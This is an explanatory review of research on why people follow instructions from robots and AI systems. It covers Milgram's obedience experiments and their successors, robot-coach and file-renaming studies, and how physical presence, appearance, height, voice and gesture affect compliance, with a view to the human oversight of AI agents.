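# Why people follow instructions from machines: social presence, perceived authority and the oversight of AI agents

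## What it means to comply with a machine

People take instructions from machines every day. A navigation app tells a driver where to turn, and a warehouse scanner tells a worker which shelf to visit next. Mostly they follow because it suits them. Psychologists and roboticists have been more interested in cases where people do what a machine asks even though they would rather not. They have studied these cases mainly in laboratories, with talking robots. Such cases can also arise when someone supervises an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little human help. Before it deletes files or spends money, an agent may send an approval request, which asks a person to permit the action. An agent's operator is the person who supervises it and can approve, refuse or stop its actions.

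In one experiment at the University of Manitoba, a participant sits at a computer changing file extensions from .jpg to .png. The researchers have already said three times, twice aloud and once in writing, that the participant can leave at any point. At another desk is a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. Eventually the participant asks to stop, and after some back and forth the robot replies that the experiment requires them to continue. The participant argues, then goes back to renaming files. The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?*, by James Young and Derek Cormier, describes the study and reports that 46% of the people supervised by the robot lasted the full 80 minutes.

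Participants may have kept renaming files for different reasons. Some may have felt it was rude to walk out on something that talks back. Others may have seen the robot as the experimenter and followed its instructions, as people do with experimenters. Some may have thought very little about the robot and a good deal about the researchers, who had put it there and evidently wanted more data. Others may have assumed that a machine with "advanced artificial intelligence", as the researchers introduced it, knew how much data was enough. An observer could not tell these reasons apart just by watching participants rename files.

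### Compliance, obedience, conformity and reliance

Compliance means doing what another party has requested, whatever the reason. A traveller who rounds up a fare for charity at a ticket machine's request has complied, whether out of kindness or just to get past the screen. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004) add in their research review, *Social Influence*, that the request can be implicit, as long as the person recognises the pressure to respond in a certain way.

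Obedience is a narrower kind of compliance, in which a person follows an order from a party they believe has the authority to give it. For example, a visitor obeys a security robot at a factory gate if it orders them back to the front desk and they go because it seems to be in charge of the gate.

Conformity means shifting one's answer or behaviour towards that of others without being asked to. For example, a person conforms if they can see which line is longest but pick a wrong one after three robots at the table have each picked it.

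Reliance means acting on a machine's advice or output because one expects it to be right, as when a pharmacist dispenses the dose a program has calculated. Reliance can be told from obedience by what the person does on learning that the machine is wrong. The pharmacist stops at once, whereas the visitor at the gate may still turn back despite thinking that the robot has muddled the appointments.

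Some psychologists define obedience more strictly. Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, treat it as a special case of compliance in which the order clashes with the person's own values. Their first experiment also shows how much the force of an order depends on its framing. An experimenter instructed 45 adults to drop live beetles, one at a time, into a modified coffee grinder and press the button. A hidden false bottom kept the beetles safe. The grinder and the stated purpose were the same for everyone, but 23 people received a plain instruction, while the experimenter stressed to the other 22 that the decision was theirs. In the first group 22 people went ahead, 19 of them without urging. In the second group only 7 did.

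Under the stricter definition, the people renaming files hardly obeyed anyone, because their task was dull and harmless. Under the broader one, they obeyed if they believed the robot had authority over the session, but whether they believed this is the point in doubt.

### Presence and authority

Social presence is the feeling of dealing with another social being rather than a device. The feeling belongs to the person, so the same robot may produce it strongly in one participant and barely at all in another. Researchers often try to raise or lower it through embodiment, which means having a physical body. Their experiments usually compare a robot in the room with the same robot on a screen. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which a physical body strengthened the feeling of social presence. But people can feel strong social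 presence without a body in the room, as when talking to a friend on the telephone, and a physical object such as a parked forklift may produce none.

Apparent agency is the impression that a machine acts from its own goals and decisions. It often accompanies social presence, but someone can enjoy a remote-controlled robot's company while knowing that a person chooses its words.

Perceived authority is the belief that a party has the standing to give instructions in a given setting. A lifeguard, for example, can order swimmers out of the water but has no say over what they eat. This belief can have several sources, including position, meaning rank or role in a hierarchy, and expertise. Cialdini and Goldstein trace this distinction to work by French and Raven in 1959 and use it to separate obedience, which rests on position, from mere compliance. An expert's influence comes from the expert's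 own qualities, such as credibility, while a superior's comes from the social structure around them. Authority based on expertise therefore overlaps with reliance, and a person who follows an expert machine may not feel commanded.

Delegated authority is standing that a superior lends to a subordinate or a machine. A substitute teacher has it. A machine's position is nearly always delegated, because a robot has no rank until a person gives it one. *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, by Chang, Rea and colleagues, makes this point about a series of earlier experiments in which a human researcher had to introduce each robot as an experimenter or a coach before it could act as one. The person or organisation on whose authority a machine acts is its principal.

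People may also comply with a machine that they grant no authority of its own, because they believe its request expresses what its designers or deployers want. This belief is relayed intent. The researchers who ran the file-renaming study saw signs of something similar. In a passage in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, they describe a possible "deflection of the authority role from the robot to a person". Researchers use the term source orientation for the underlying question of whom a user takes to be speaking, such as the machine or its programmer.

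Delegated authority and relayed intent are easy to confuse because both put a human behind the machine, but they differ when the machine seems to go wrong. A machine with delegated authority keeps it even when it gives a strange order, as a deputy would, whereas a machine that relays someone's intent no longer shows what that person wants if the message is garbled. Young and Cormier mention in their World Economic Forum article that some participants said afterwards that the robot may have been broken, although they had carried on. Relayed intent does not easily explain why those participants continued, unless they reasoned that the researchers would want the files renamed whatever state the robot was in.

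### Milgram's procedure and its milder successors

Much of the research on unwilling compliance with robots borrows from the procedure in Milgram's (1963) *Behavioral Study of Obedience*. Milgram recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what he presented as a study of memory and learning at Yale. Each received $4.50, which he could keep whatever happened. A rigged draw made the participant the "teacher" and an accomplice the "learner", who was strapped into a chair in an adjacent room. The teacher tested the learner on word pairs. For every wrong answer, he had to deliver what he believed was an electric shock, one step stronger each time, using a panel of 30 switches that ran from 15 to 450 volts. The learner received no shocks, but at 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and the teacher heard nothing from him after that.

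When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four scripted sentences, called prods, using each only if the last had failed. The first was "Please continue" and the second was "The experiment requires that you continue". The experimenter then said that going on was absolutely essential, and finally that the teacher had no other choice. If the teacher still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended. The experimenter restarted the sequence each time the teacher showed new reluctance.

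Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) went to 450 volts. Milgram had described the set-up to 14 psychology students, who expected, on average, that about 1% would go that far. The experimenter had no means of punishing anyone who left. He was a high school biology teacher playing a part in a grey technician's coat, so any authority he had came from what the participants believed about him and the place. Milgram listed Yale's reputation, which he called "background authority", among the likely reasons for the result.

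The 65% figure comes from one version of Milgram's experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6% continued to the end. Rates in individual versions ranged from 1 in 40 to 37 in 40. Psychologists still argue over whether these people were following orders or helping a scientific project they believed in.

Milgram's procedure put people under severe strain, and researchers can no longer run it in its original form. Jerry Burger published a milder replication in 2009. According to Uzelac and Yang's *Obedience to Authority*, Burger stopped the session at 150 volts, where the learner protests aloud, because most of Milgram's participants who passed that point had continued to the end. Burger also screened out people who might react badly, told participants several times that they could leave and keep their payment,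 and cut the sample shock from 45 volts to 15. A clinical psychologist played the experimenter and was told to stop at any sign of excessive stress. Seventy per cent of Burger's participants continued past 150 volts, against 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version, a difference that was not statistically significant. Researchers still use the shortened scale. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) report that 36 of 40 participants went to 150 volts when, as in Milgram's original, they only had to check the learner's answers.

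Robot researchers kept Milgram's prods and the freedom to leave, but replaced the shocks with tedium. Young and Cormier modelled their file-renaming study on Milgram's experiments and on a recent, gentler re-creation. Haring and colleagues had a robot "coach" urge people to keep practising a difficult task, spotting vehicles in radar images, after they had asked to move on. Both teams left out Milgram's last prod, the claim that the participant has no choice. The 46% rate for renaming files therefore isn't directly comparable with the 65% rate for shocking a stranger. The robot studies show how people put up with boredom when they are free to leave, which is arguably closer to most working life.

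### One compliance rate, several explanations

A robot in a laboratory usually has a body in the room, a role in the session, and a human experimenter behind it. If half the participants do what it asks, any of the three might be responsible. These influences are easy to conflate, as the wording of the Manitoba study shows. In a passage quoted by UM Today, the university's news outlet, the researchers credit the robot with an "authoritative social presence", which combines the two leading explanations, authority and social presence.

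The obvious remedy is to take the three away one at a time. Each explanation then predicts something different.

| Explanation | Without the body (same machine, on a screen) | Without the role (machine in the room, in charge of nothing) | Without the backing (nobody stands behind its requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence | Compliance falls | Little change | Little change |
| Authority by position or delegation | Little change | Compliance falls | Compliance falls once people know |
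| Authority by expertise | Little change | Little change if the machine still seems competent | Little change if the machine still seems competent |
| Relayed intent | Little change | Little change if people still think its makers want this | Compliance falls |

Real experiments don't separate these factors as cleanly as the table does. A robot on a screen may feel less present and also look less like the official experimenter, so removing its body can weaken its role. Removing the role often removes the backing too. In *Please continue, we need more data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) of the Manitoba group found no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed, though this doesn't show that there is none. They suggested that its perceived authority status may matter more. Chang and colleagues changed a robot's behaviour in videos shown to 942 people online, and compliance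 rose even though the viewers rated the robot as having less authority. On that evidence, perceived authority doesn't fully explain compliance either.

Milgram tried rough versions of all three removals with human authorities, and Haslam and colleagues report the counts. With the experimenter in the room, 25 of 40 participants went to 450 volts. When he left and gave them a telephone number, 9 of 40 did. When he left recorded instructions, the closest Milgram came to testing a machine, 15 of 40 did. The experimenter's role and the Yale setting hadn't changed, so his presence seems to have mattered a lot, although his absence also meant that nobody was checking.

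To test the effect of the experimenter's role, Milgram had a supposed fellow participant take it over. When the departing experimenter had given this man authority to choose the shock levels, 11 of 20 participants continued to the highest shock. When the man only suggested levels, without that authority, 4 of 20 did. Haslam and colleagues think the rate probably dropped because the second version also lacked any explicit direction to raise the shocks, so the comparison may make lent authority look more effective than it was.

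To reduce the institutional backing, Milgram moved the study from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, an industrial city, where 19 of 40 participants went to the end, compared with 26 of 40 in the matching version at Yale. When he repeated the Yale version with different actors, 20 of 40 went to the end, a drop almost as large as the one in Bridgeport. The difference between Yale and Bridgeport therefore doesn't prove that a prestigious setting produces obedience, although textbooks often say it does.

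## Does a body in the room make people comply?

People obeyed Milgram's experimenter much less when he left the room and gave his instructions by telephone. If a feeling of company also explains why people comply with robots, they should comply less when the robot is in another room and appears on a screen. Roboticists have been comparing robots in the room with robots on a screen for about twenty years, with mixed results.

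Researchers use the word embodiment for several properties at once, which is part of the trouble. A robot can be in the room with someone, look human, or be large, and it can easily have one of these properties without the others. The Nao in the file-renaming study was in the room and looked fairly human, but it stood not much higher than an adult's knee. A service table on wheels can be in the room, and quite tall, without looking human at all. A life-size video of a humanoid robot looks human and large, but the robot isn't in the room. When experimenters replace a robot with its picture on a monitor, they often make it smaller as well as removing it from the room.

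### An unusual request about books

In *The effect of presence on human-robot interaction*, Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2008) at Yale had people work with a humanoid robot on simple book-moving tasks. Some participants had the robot in front of them, and others saw it on video. Each task tested either greetings, cooperation, trust or personal space.

Participants readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it whether or not it was in the room. But when it gave an unusual instruction, people who had the robot in the room were more likely to do what it asked. They also kept a greater distance from it.

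Gestures are hard to read on a flat screen, and someone who can't tell where an arm is pointing may ignore a strange instruction because they think they have misunderstood it. This probably doesn't explain the pattern, though, because Bainbridge and colleagues found the same result when they added three-dimensional information to make the video less ambiguous.

The result favours social presence over relayed intent as an explanation for compliance. The same researchers ran every version of the experiment and presumably wanted the same things from participants, yet people complied less when the robot was on a screen. Authority by position probably had little effect, since the robot was a partner in the task and not its supervisor.

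The distance people kept is harder to interpret. They may have been respecting the robot's personal space, as they would a stranger's, or they may have been avoiding its moving parts, which is sensible with a physical robot but unnecessary with a picture of one.

The unusual instruction may similarly be a poor test of trust. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) note that researchers often use compliance as a behavioural measure of trust, and that participants typically agree, when asked, that they complied because they trusted the system. But people might also follow a strange instruction because refusing is awkward, or because they assume that anything odd in a laboratory is part of the study. A robot in the room could plausibly make refusing more awkward without increasing people's trust in it.

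### More practice for a robot coach

Haring and colleagues tested presence with a task much closer to Milgram's. In their first study, 60 people from a university campus in the American Midwest looked for hostile vehicles in blurry radar images. The researchers excluded 14 others, five of them because they knew Milgram's work. Participants were told to practise until they felt ready for a test with a pass mark of 850 points. A coach called Alex gave feedback after every image.

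After each set of 25 images, the screen showed a summary score. The researchers made up these scores and always set them slightly above the pass mark, which gave participants a good reason to think they were ready for the test, though no test existed. Whenever a participant tried to move on, Alex urged more practice, up to four times. In the third prompt, Alex conceded that the participant's performance was adequate. In the fourth, Alex called it sufficient but still insisted that more practice was "absolutely essential". A fifth attempt to move on ended the session.

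Haring and colleagues measured compliance as the time between the first attempt to move on and the fifth. Someone who ignored Alex and kept pressing the button would score close to zero. Two people scored zero, both coached by the least human-looking robot.

Alex was either a woman following a script, a Nao robot, or a Roomba. The researchers had covered the Roomba's controls with a 3D-printed shell and mounted a webcam on top, so that it would remind people less of a vacuum cleaner. The two robots spoke in the same synthetic voice. For half the participants, Alex was next to their desk, and for the other half, Alex appeared on live video from an adjacent room. Each of the six combinations had ten participants.

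Participants practised for about 551 seconds before first trying to move on, with no significant differences between the groups. After that, those with the human coach continued for another 1,292 seconds on average, compared with 574 for the Nao and 588 for the Roomba. Participants with a coach in the room continued for 936 seconds, against 700 for those with a coach on video. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), but met it when the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised beforehand (p = 0.047).

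Those two p-values are too close to count one as a failure and the other as a discovery. Presence had no significant effect on the number of images people examined, a second measure of the same compliance (p = 0.18). The best reading is that a coach in the room may have added about four minutes of practice.

Even that four-minute gap may not be due to the robots, because the averages of 936 and 700 seconds include the 20 people who had the human coach. If presence made no difference for the robots, the human coach could still have produced the whole gap by keeping people practising about 709 seconds longer in person than on video. Haring and colleagues tested whether presence mattered more for some coaches than for others and found no significant sign that it did, but such a test is weak with ten people in each combination. Their study therefore offers little evidence that a robot in the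 room gets more compliance than the same robot on a screen.

The choice of coach mattered much more, with a gap of around 711 seconds between the human and the robots, three times the gap between coaches in the room and on a screen. Still, people with a robot coach continued a tedious task for nearly ten minutes after asking to stop. No group practised without a coach, so the robots might not account for all of that time. People might have continued for just as long if the same four sentences had appeared as text on the monitor. The researchers suggest leaving out the visible and audible coach in future work.

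### Feeling its presence without following its advice

A robot in the room can influence people through social presence only if it makes them feel that someone is there. In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (2007), Powers, Kiesler and colleagues measured both that feeling and people's behaviour. They had 113 people discuss their health habits with a machine that asked about exercise, diet and flossing, then about more embarrassing matters, such as whether they had ever said something to hurt someone's feelings.

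Some participants talked in person to Pearl, a robot 135 centimetres tall with an animated face. Others saw Pearl on live video, projected at life size on a large screen. The rest talked to an animated character modelled on Pearl, either on that screen or on an ordinary monitor. Pearl's size and appearance were nearly the same in the room and on the projection, so those two groups differed mainly in whether the robot was physically present.

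Participants felt a stronger sense of presence when Pearl was in the room, rating it 5.0 on average, compared with 4.3 when Pearl was on video and about 4 for the animated character. They also found Pearl more helpful in person and thought better of its personality. Their behaviour differed much less. People who had met Pearl in person were slightly more likely to say they would exercise, floss or eat salad in the coming week, but the difference from the video group was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

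The researchers then pointed out a bowl of snack bars, some healthier than others, and later counted what each person ate. Calorie intake didn't differ between the groups. The same team later reported that people advised by the robot in the room were more likely to choose a healthy snack, so the effect on eating remains uncertain.

Participants averaged about 16 words on their own bad behaviour whether Pearl was in the room or on video, compared with 29 for the animated character on the monitor and 23 for the one on the large screen. Powers and colleagues took this as a sign that people worried more about being judged by the robot. If so, a robot can make people self-conscious without being in the room.

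Participants also remembered less of what Pearl had told them in person. When asked which activities people use to keep their minds active, they recalled 1.4 of Pearl's suggestions, compared with 2 in the video group and 2.5 in the animated character group. The researchers suspect that the robot was distracting. If so, physical presence may not simply increase compliance, because people can't follow advice they didn't take in.

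Kidd and Breazeal had already questioned whether being in the same room matters in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions* (2004). In their first experiment, 32 people moved coloured blocks at the request of a human, a robot and an animated copy of the robot. A screen hid everything except each character's eyes. People found the robot more enjoyable, credible and informative than the animation. However, the robot was both in front of them and a real machine, so either difference could explain the ratings.

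To separate the two, the researchers seated another 82 people across a table from either a robot or a television showing the same robot live from the next room. Participants worked through a survival problem with the robot or listened to it teach a lesson. Their ratings of its trustworthiness, reliability and other qualities did not differ significantly between the robot and the television. Kidd and Breazeal concluded that people respond to a robot as something real, wherever it is. That is a large conclusion to draw from the absence of a difference, and the study measured opinions, not compliance. But *Gaze Cueing and the Role of Presence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Friebe, 2023) describes a later experiment by Mollahosseini with a similar result, in which people responded about equally to a robot in the room and a robot on video, but differently to animated characters.

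*The benefit of being physically present*, a broader survey of 33 experiments, found instead that robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen, even when the screen showed the same robot. The survey looked at the direction of each result, so it doesn't show how large the effect is. A body in the room probably does help a robot persuade people, but the experiments by Haring and Powers suggest that the help can be slight, and that people may feel a robot's presence quite strongly without complying much more with its requests.

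### Looking human

Haring and colleagues expected people to comply more with the Nao than with the Roomba. The Nao scores about 46 on a published 0-to-100 scale of robots' human-likeness, and the researchers estimated that their modified Roomba would score less than 1. But people did almost the same amount of extra practice for both robots.

The researchers wondered whether both robots were too small and cute to impress anyone. For their second study, they added Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot about six feet tall. They recruited 94 cadets at the US Air Force Academy and included 91 in the analysis. The task and prompts stayed the same, but every coach was now in the room.

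| Coach | Human-likeness (0 to 100) | Extra practice, civilians (seconds) | Extra practice, cadets (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | n/a | 1,292 | 1,656 |
| Nao | 46 | 574 | 527 |
| Modified Roomba | under 1 | 588 | 685 |
| Baxter | 27 | not used | 469 |

The differences among the three robots were not statistically significant. If anything, the cadets practised longest for the robot that looked least human and shortest for the one closest to human size. The cadets practised for about as long as the civilians had, although Haring and colleagues had thought that people trained to follow orders might comply more.

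The human coach again did far better than any robot. In the second study she was a fourth-year cadet, and most of the academy's participant pool were in their first year. Some of them may have continued because a senior cadet told them to, and no robot in the study had that seniority. Seniority can't be the whole explanation, though, since the civilians also practised more than twice as long for a human.

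Other researchers have also mostly found no effect of a robot's appearance on compliance. The Manitoba group varied its robots' bodies and found no effect on obedience. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews earlier work in which several other teams made robots more or less human-like and saw no significant change in compliance.

A robot's behaviour may matter more than its shape. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) cites the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke's distinction between physical embodiment and functional embodiment, which concerns what a robot can do and how it acts. Haring's coaches differed mostly in physical embodiment. The Nao and the Roomba spoke the same sentences in the same voice and moved very little, so participants may have attributed much the same mind to both.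 On this view, the comparison shows only that a human-like shape adds little by itself. A robot that also behaved like a person might get more compliance.

### Being large

People tend to see taller people as having more authority, and they comply more readily with a tall person's requests. If the same were true of robots, designers could make them more commanding by making them taller. Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, tested this with a robotic service table on wheels that had no human features. It was built from stackable modules, so the researchers could make it either 95 or 132 centimetres tall without changing its colour, shape or materials.

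Forty-four students came to a laboratory for a ten-minute test in which they named the ink colours of printed words. A researcher then told each student that the experiment was over and went to fetch their course credit. While the student waited in an armchair, a robot drove in with a tablet on top. A message on the tablet invited the student to volunteer for a personality questionnaire of 300 questions, with a chance to stop after every 25. The robot didn't speak, and a hidden researcher steered it by remote control.

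The robot's height made no significant difference to whether people took up the invitation. Seventeen of the 22 students who met the short robot picked up the tablet, as did 15 of the 22 who met the tall one. But the students answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short robot and only 80.6 for the tall one. That difference is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05) and comes from a small sample, so another team would need to replicate it before anyone used it to redesign a robot.

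The most likely explanation is comfort. On a nine-point scale, students reported discomfort of 1.87 with the short robot and 2.74 with the tall one, and in interviews they spoke more warmly of the short one. They did not rate either version as more competent. The students were seated, so the taller robot may have loomed over them. Faber and colleagues mention earlier work in which people preferred talking to a robot that stayed below their eye level.

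The students said they volunteered because they wanted to help or were curious, and they didn't connect their decision with the robot's characteristics. The robot was also asking for a favour after the official business had ended and didn't claim to be in charge of anything, so it had no authority that extra height could strengthen. Height might help a robot that guards a gate, by making people slightly uncomfortable standing next to it.

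Haring's result with Baxter counts somewhat against that possibility, because Baxter had a role as coach and the cadets still practiced no more for it than for the smaller robots. *Impact of robot size and number on human-robot persuasion* (2024) also found, across experiments with 73 people, that the little Nao was more persuasive than Pepper, a humanoid about twice its height. Pepper and Baxter both differ from the Nao in much besides height, so of these experiments only the one with the service table isolates size.

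Height may work differently when a person is visibly behind the machine. Faber and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Rae, Takayama and Mutlu with telepresence robots, which let people talk to others remotely. When the robot was shorter than the participant, the person speaking through it had less authority and the participant felt more dominant. Height may therefore add to the authority a person already has, but not create authority for a machine that has none.

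### Odd requests and routine ones

The Yale experiment gives the clearest evidence that presence increases compliance, but only for a strange request. This may be a coincidence, but there are reasons to expect it. If a robot helping to tidy an office asked someone to put a book on a shelf, most people would do it whether the robot was standing beside them or speaking from a monitor. The request makes sense and takes little effort, so the robot's presence could increase compliance very little.

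Now suppose the robot asks the person to put the book in the freezer. The person has to decide whether the request is intended or a mistake. If the robot is only a picture on a monitor, the request is easy to dismiss as a glitch, and ignoring it is not especially rude. It is more awkward to ignore a robot that is an arm's length away and seems able to see what happens to the book. A person who can't find a good reason for the request may decide based on how awkward it would be to ignore it. Friebe makes the related suggestion that physical presence may help a robot more in complex interactions than in simple ones.

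Several of the weaker results fit this idea. Pearl gave ordinary advice about flossing and salad, and its presence in the room made little difference. Kidd and Breazeal's robot also gave people no reason to think it was malfunctioning, and they rated it about the same on television as in person.

Haring's experiment is a less obvious case. People usually understand a request for more practice, even when they find it tiresome and refuse. The later prompts were stranger, because Alex said that the participant had done well enough and then asked for more anyway. If presence matters because a request is odd, the gap between having the robot in the room and seeing it on a screen should have widened from the first prompt to the fourth. A single total for the time between the first and fifth attempts can't show whether it did.

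*The Effect of Interdependence and Co-presence on Compliance with a Rule-breaking Robot* (Geitung, 2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, seems at first to count against the idea that a robot's presence makes people comply. Participants sorted boxes by colour in a virtual-reality warehouse. Occasionally a box's colour was unclear, and a virtual robot asked the participant to break the rules of the task. In one version, the robot had been bringing the participant the boxes. In the other, it did unrelated work nearby, which Geitung treats as a lower degree of co-presence. Neither compliance nor hesitation differed significantly between the versions.

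This is a weak test of presence, since the robot was virtual and close by in both versions, and the amount of teamwork changed along with co-presence. Geitung also lists a possible ceiling effect as a limitation, because compliance may have been so high that it had little room to rise. Participants' comments suggested that the logic of the task mattered more to them than their relationship with the robot. Breaking a rule is also not always odd, since a request to bend the rules may seem a sensible way to get the job done when they don't clearly cover a box.

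The Yale result also has a ceiling problem, because people complied with the ordinary requests so readily that the robot's presence could hardly have increased their compliance. An ordinary request that many people wanted to refuse might have shown the same effect as the unusual one. A better experiment would include an easily understood request tedious enough for about half the participants to refuse, and a strange request that meets equal resistance. If moving the robot into the room raised compliance with both by the same amount, the effect would depend on people's reluctance rather than the strangeness of the request.

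## What voice and gesture add

In Haring's experiments, people practised for about as long with the Nao as with the modified Roomba, which spoke in the same synthetic voice. The voice may have mattered more than the robot's body.

A machine's voice can affect people in two ways. It can make them feel that someone is there even without a visible body, which may be why some drivers argue with their satnav. It also delivers the request, in a tone that can make it sound optional or urgent. Gestures usually tell people less. A robot that turns its head towards someone may seem to have noticed them, but they still have to guess what to do. So if people comply more once a robot starts talking, they may be responding to the feeling that someone is there, or they may simply have learned what to do.

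### A robot at a closed door

*Vid2Real HRI* (Hauser, Chan and colleagues, 2024) compared speech with body language in a chance meeting between a four-legged robot and a passer-by. The robot walks up to a building's entrance but can't open the door, and the passer-by can let it in by pushing a button. The researchers filmed this from the passer-by's point of view, and 385 people in the United States each watched four versions in random order.

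In the baseline version, the robot stopped at the door and waited. In a second, it turned its head towards the passer-by and then back to the door. In a third, it said, "Excuse me, can you open the door for me?" The fourth combined the speech with the head movements.

After each video, participants rated the robot's social intelligence, for example whether it noticed people and could figure out what they were thinking. They also rated how well the behavior of the person in the video matched what they would have done themselves. The researchers used this second rating to measure compliance. Both scales ran from 1 to 5.

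| Robot's behaviour | Likely compliance | Perceived social intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.37 | 3.15 |
| Body language | 3.70 | 3.60 |
| Speech | 4.28 | 3.61 |
| Speech and body language | 4.38 | 3.83 |

Once the robot spoke, turning its head made it seem more socially intelligent but had little effect on compliance. The 0.09-point difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

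Participants found the robot that only spoke and the robot that only used body language about equally intelligent. The difference was so small that the researchers calculated they would need 6,902 people to detect it reliably. Yet participants were considerably more willing to help the robot that spoke.

This fits poorly with the presence explanation. Hauser and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to help a robot the more socially intelligent it seems, but that holds only for the two extreme versions, not the two in the middle. Social intelligence is not the same as social presence, and the questionnaire item closest to presence asked whether the robot noticed human presence. Speech and body language raised that rating almost equally, by 0.80 and 0.83 points. If people helped because they felt noticed by another social being, both robots should have received about the same help.

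A simpler explanation is that only the speaking robot had asked for anything. *Vid2Real*, a poster on the study by Hauser, Chan and colleagues, quotes a participant who said the spoken request immediately made clear what the robot wanted. Another said they would not have opened the door without knowing who owned the robot and why it needed to get in, which head movements could hardly have conveyed. A fairer test of presence would put the request in every version, perhaps on a sign attached to the robot, and then add the voice or the head movement.

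The researchers also tried the encounter in real life, at the same entrance, with a hidden person steering the robot. Eleven of 13 people opened the door when the robot spoke and moved its head, compared with 1 of 13 in the baseline version. The researchers didn't test speech or body language alone, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

The live result also casts some doubt on the video ratings. Online viewers gave the silent robot an average of 3.37, suggesting that they leaned towards helping it, but almost nobody helped it at the real door. It is easier to say in a questionnaire that you would help than to do it. Some people at the door may also have missed the robot altogether, since the researchers note that people can walk past too quickly to pay attention.

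### Gestures from a robot that is already talking

*Designing persuasive robots* (Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu, 2012) reports an experiment in which 32 people received suggestions from a robot that used expressive vocal cues, bodily cues such as gaze and gestures, both, or neither. People followed its suggestions more when it used these cues than when it used none, and the bodily cues were more persuasive than the vocal ones.

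The two teams' results conflict less than they appear to, because the teams meant different things by voice. In Hauser's study, adding voice gave a silent robot words. Chidambaram's robot spoke its suggestions in every version, so adding vocal cues changed only how it sounded. Both results would make sense if people first need to know what a robot is suggesting, and its movements then influence them more than its intonation does.

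The two studies do conflict on one point. When the robot was already talking, body language increased compliance in Chidambaram's experiment but added almost nothing in Hauser's. The requests may account for this. Hauser's robot made an easy request, to open a door, and participants who heard it ask already gave an average of 4.28 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. People are probably less ready to give up their own judgement for a robot's, as Chidambaram's robot asked them to, so body language could make more difference there. The measures differed too, because Chidambaram and colleagues observed what people did, while Hauser's comparison of speech and body language relied on what people said they would do.

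Chidambaram's result supports the presence explanation more strongly, because the robot gained compliance without giving people any new reason to comply. But gestures can also make a speaker look more confident, so people may have been relying on the robot's judgment. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the study had only 32 participants.

### The same words on a screen and aloud

Researchers could isolate the effect of voice by presenting the same instructions from an AI either on a screen or aloud and recording whether people comply. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, although several have come close.

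In *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) asked 343 people in the UK to imagine using a voice app, such as one for ordering taxis, that requested permission to use their data. Some people read the request, and others heard it in a synthetic female voice. Everyone then rated how likely they were to accept on a scale from 0 to 100.

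The requests had three levels of intrusiveness. The mildest taxi request was for a first name and pick-up address, which the company promised to delete after the ride. The most intrusive was for credit card details, which the company could share worldwide and keep for ten years. People were less likely to accept the middle request by voice than by text (p = 0.042 after correction). The difference between voice and text was not statistically significant for the other two requests.

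Spoken requests did slightly worse than written ones or about the same, which counts against the idea that a voice makes people comply by giving them company. Some participants said they wanted the details in writing, and one said that the AI voice "did not fill me with confidence at all". But people may want to check the details before agreeing to share data, and text is easier to check than speech. A voice might still help with a request that needs no thought, such as renaming one more file. The experiment also measured only intentions, because participants never had to hand over any data.

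Other recent experiments don't compare voice with text, or they measure something else. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, all in writing. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), language models changed people's beliefs both in writing and aloud, but the researchers compared each format with a control conversation, not with the other format. The 24 people in the audio group also saw a transcript.

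In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026), people who debated aloud said more and expressed a wider range of ideas than those who debated in writing, but the study didn't involve asking them to do anything they might have refused. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots for four weeks, but their focus was loneliness and dependence.

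In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 people used a simulated language model that answered either in text or in text with speech. Those who also heard the answers rated the system as more human-like and its information as more accurate. These ratings are decent evidence that speech adds to the impression of a social being, but they don't show that people would do more of what the system asked. A change in attitude may not bring a matching change in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), across eight persuasion strategies, how far an AI changed people's attitudes did not significantly predict how far it changed their behaviour (r = 0.18, p = 0.68).

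### Warm voices and commanding ones

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) compared voices more directly in *What's the Difference?*. They asked 81 people to diagnose patients from short descriptions. After each diagnosis, one of two AI voices either agreed or recommended a different diagnosis, and people could then change their answer. One voice was expressive, with audible breaths and the German equivalent of "um". The other was low, flat and plainly synthetic. Both gave the same explanation for any given recommendation.

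People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the cases where the AI contradicted them. The type of voice made no significant difference to how often they did so, but the estimate was imprecise, so a modest effect is still possible. People rated the expressive voice as warmer, more human-like and more trustworthy. Competence was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ, so people who wanted a correct diagnosis had little reason to prefer either voice.

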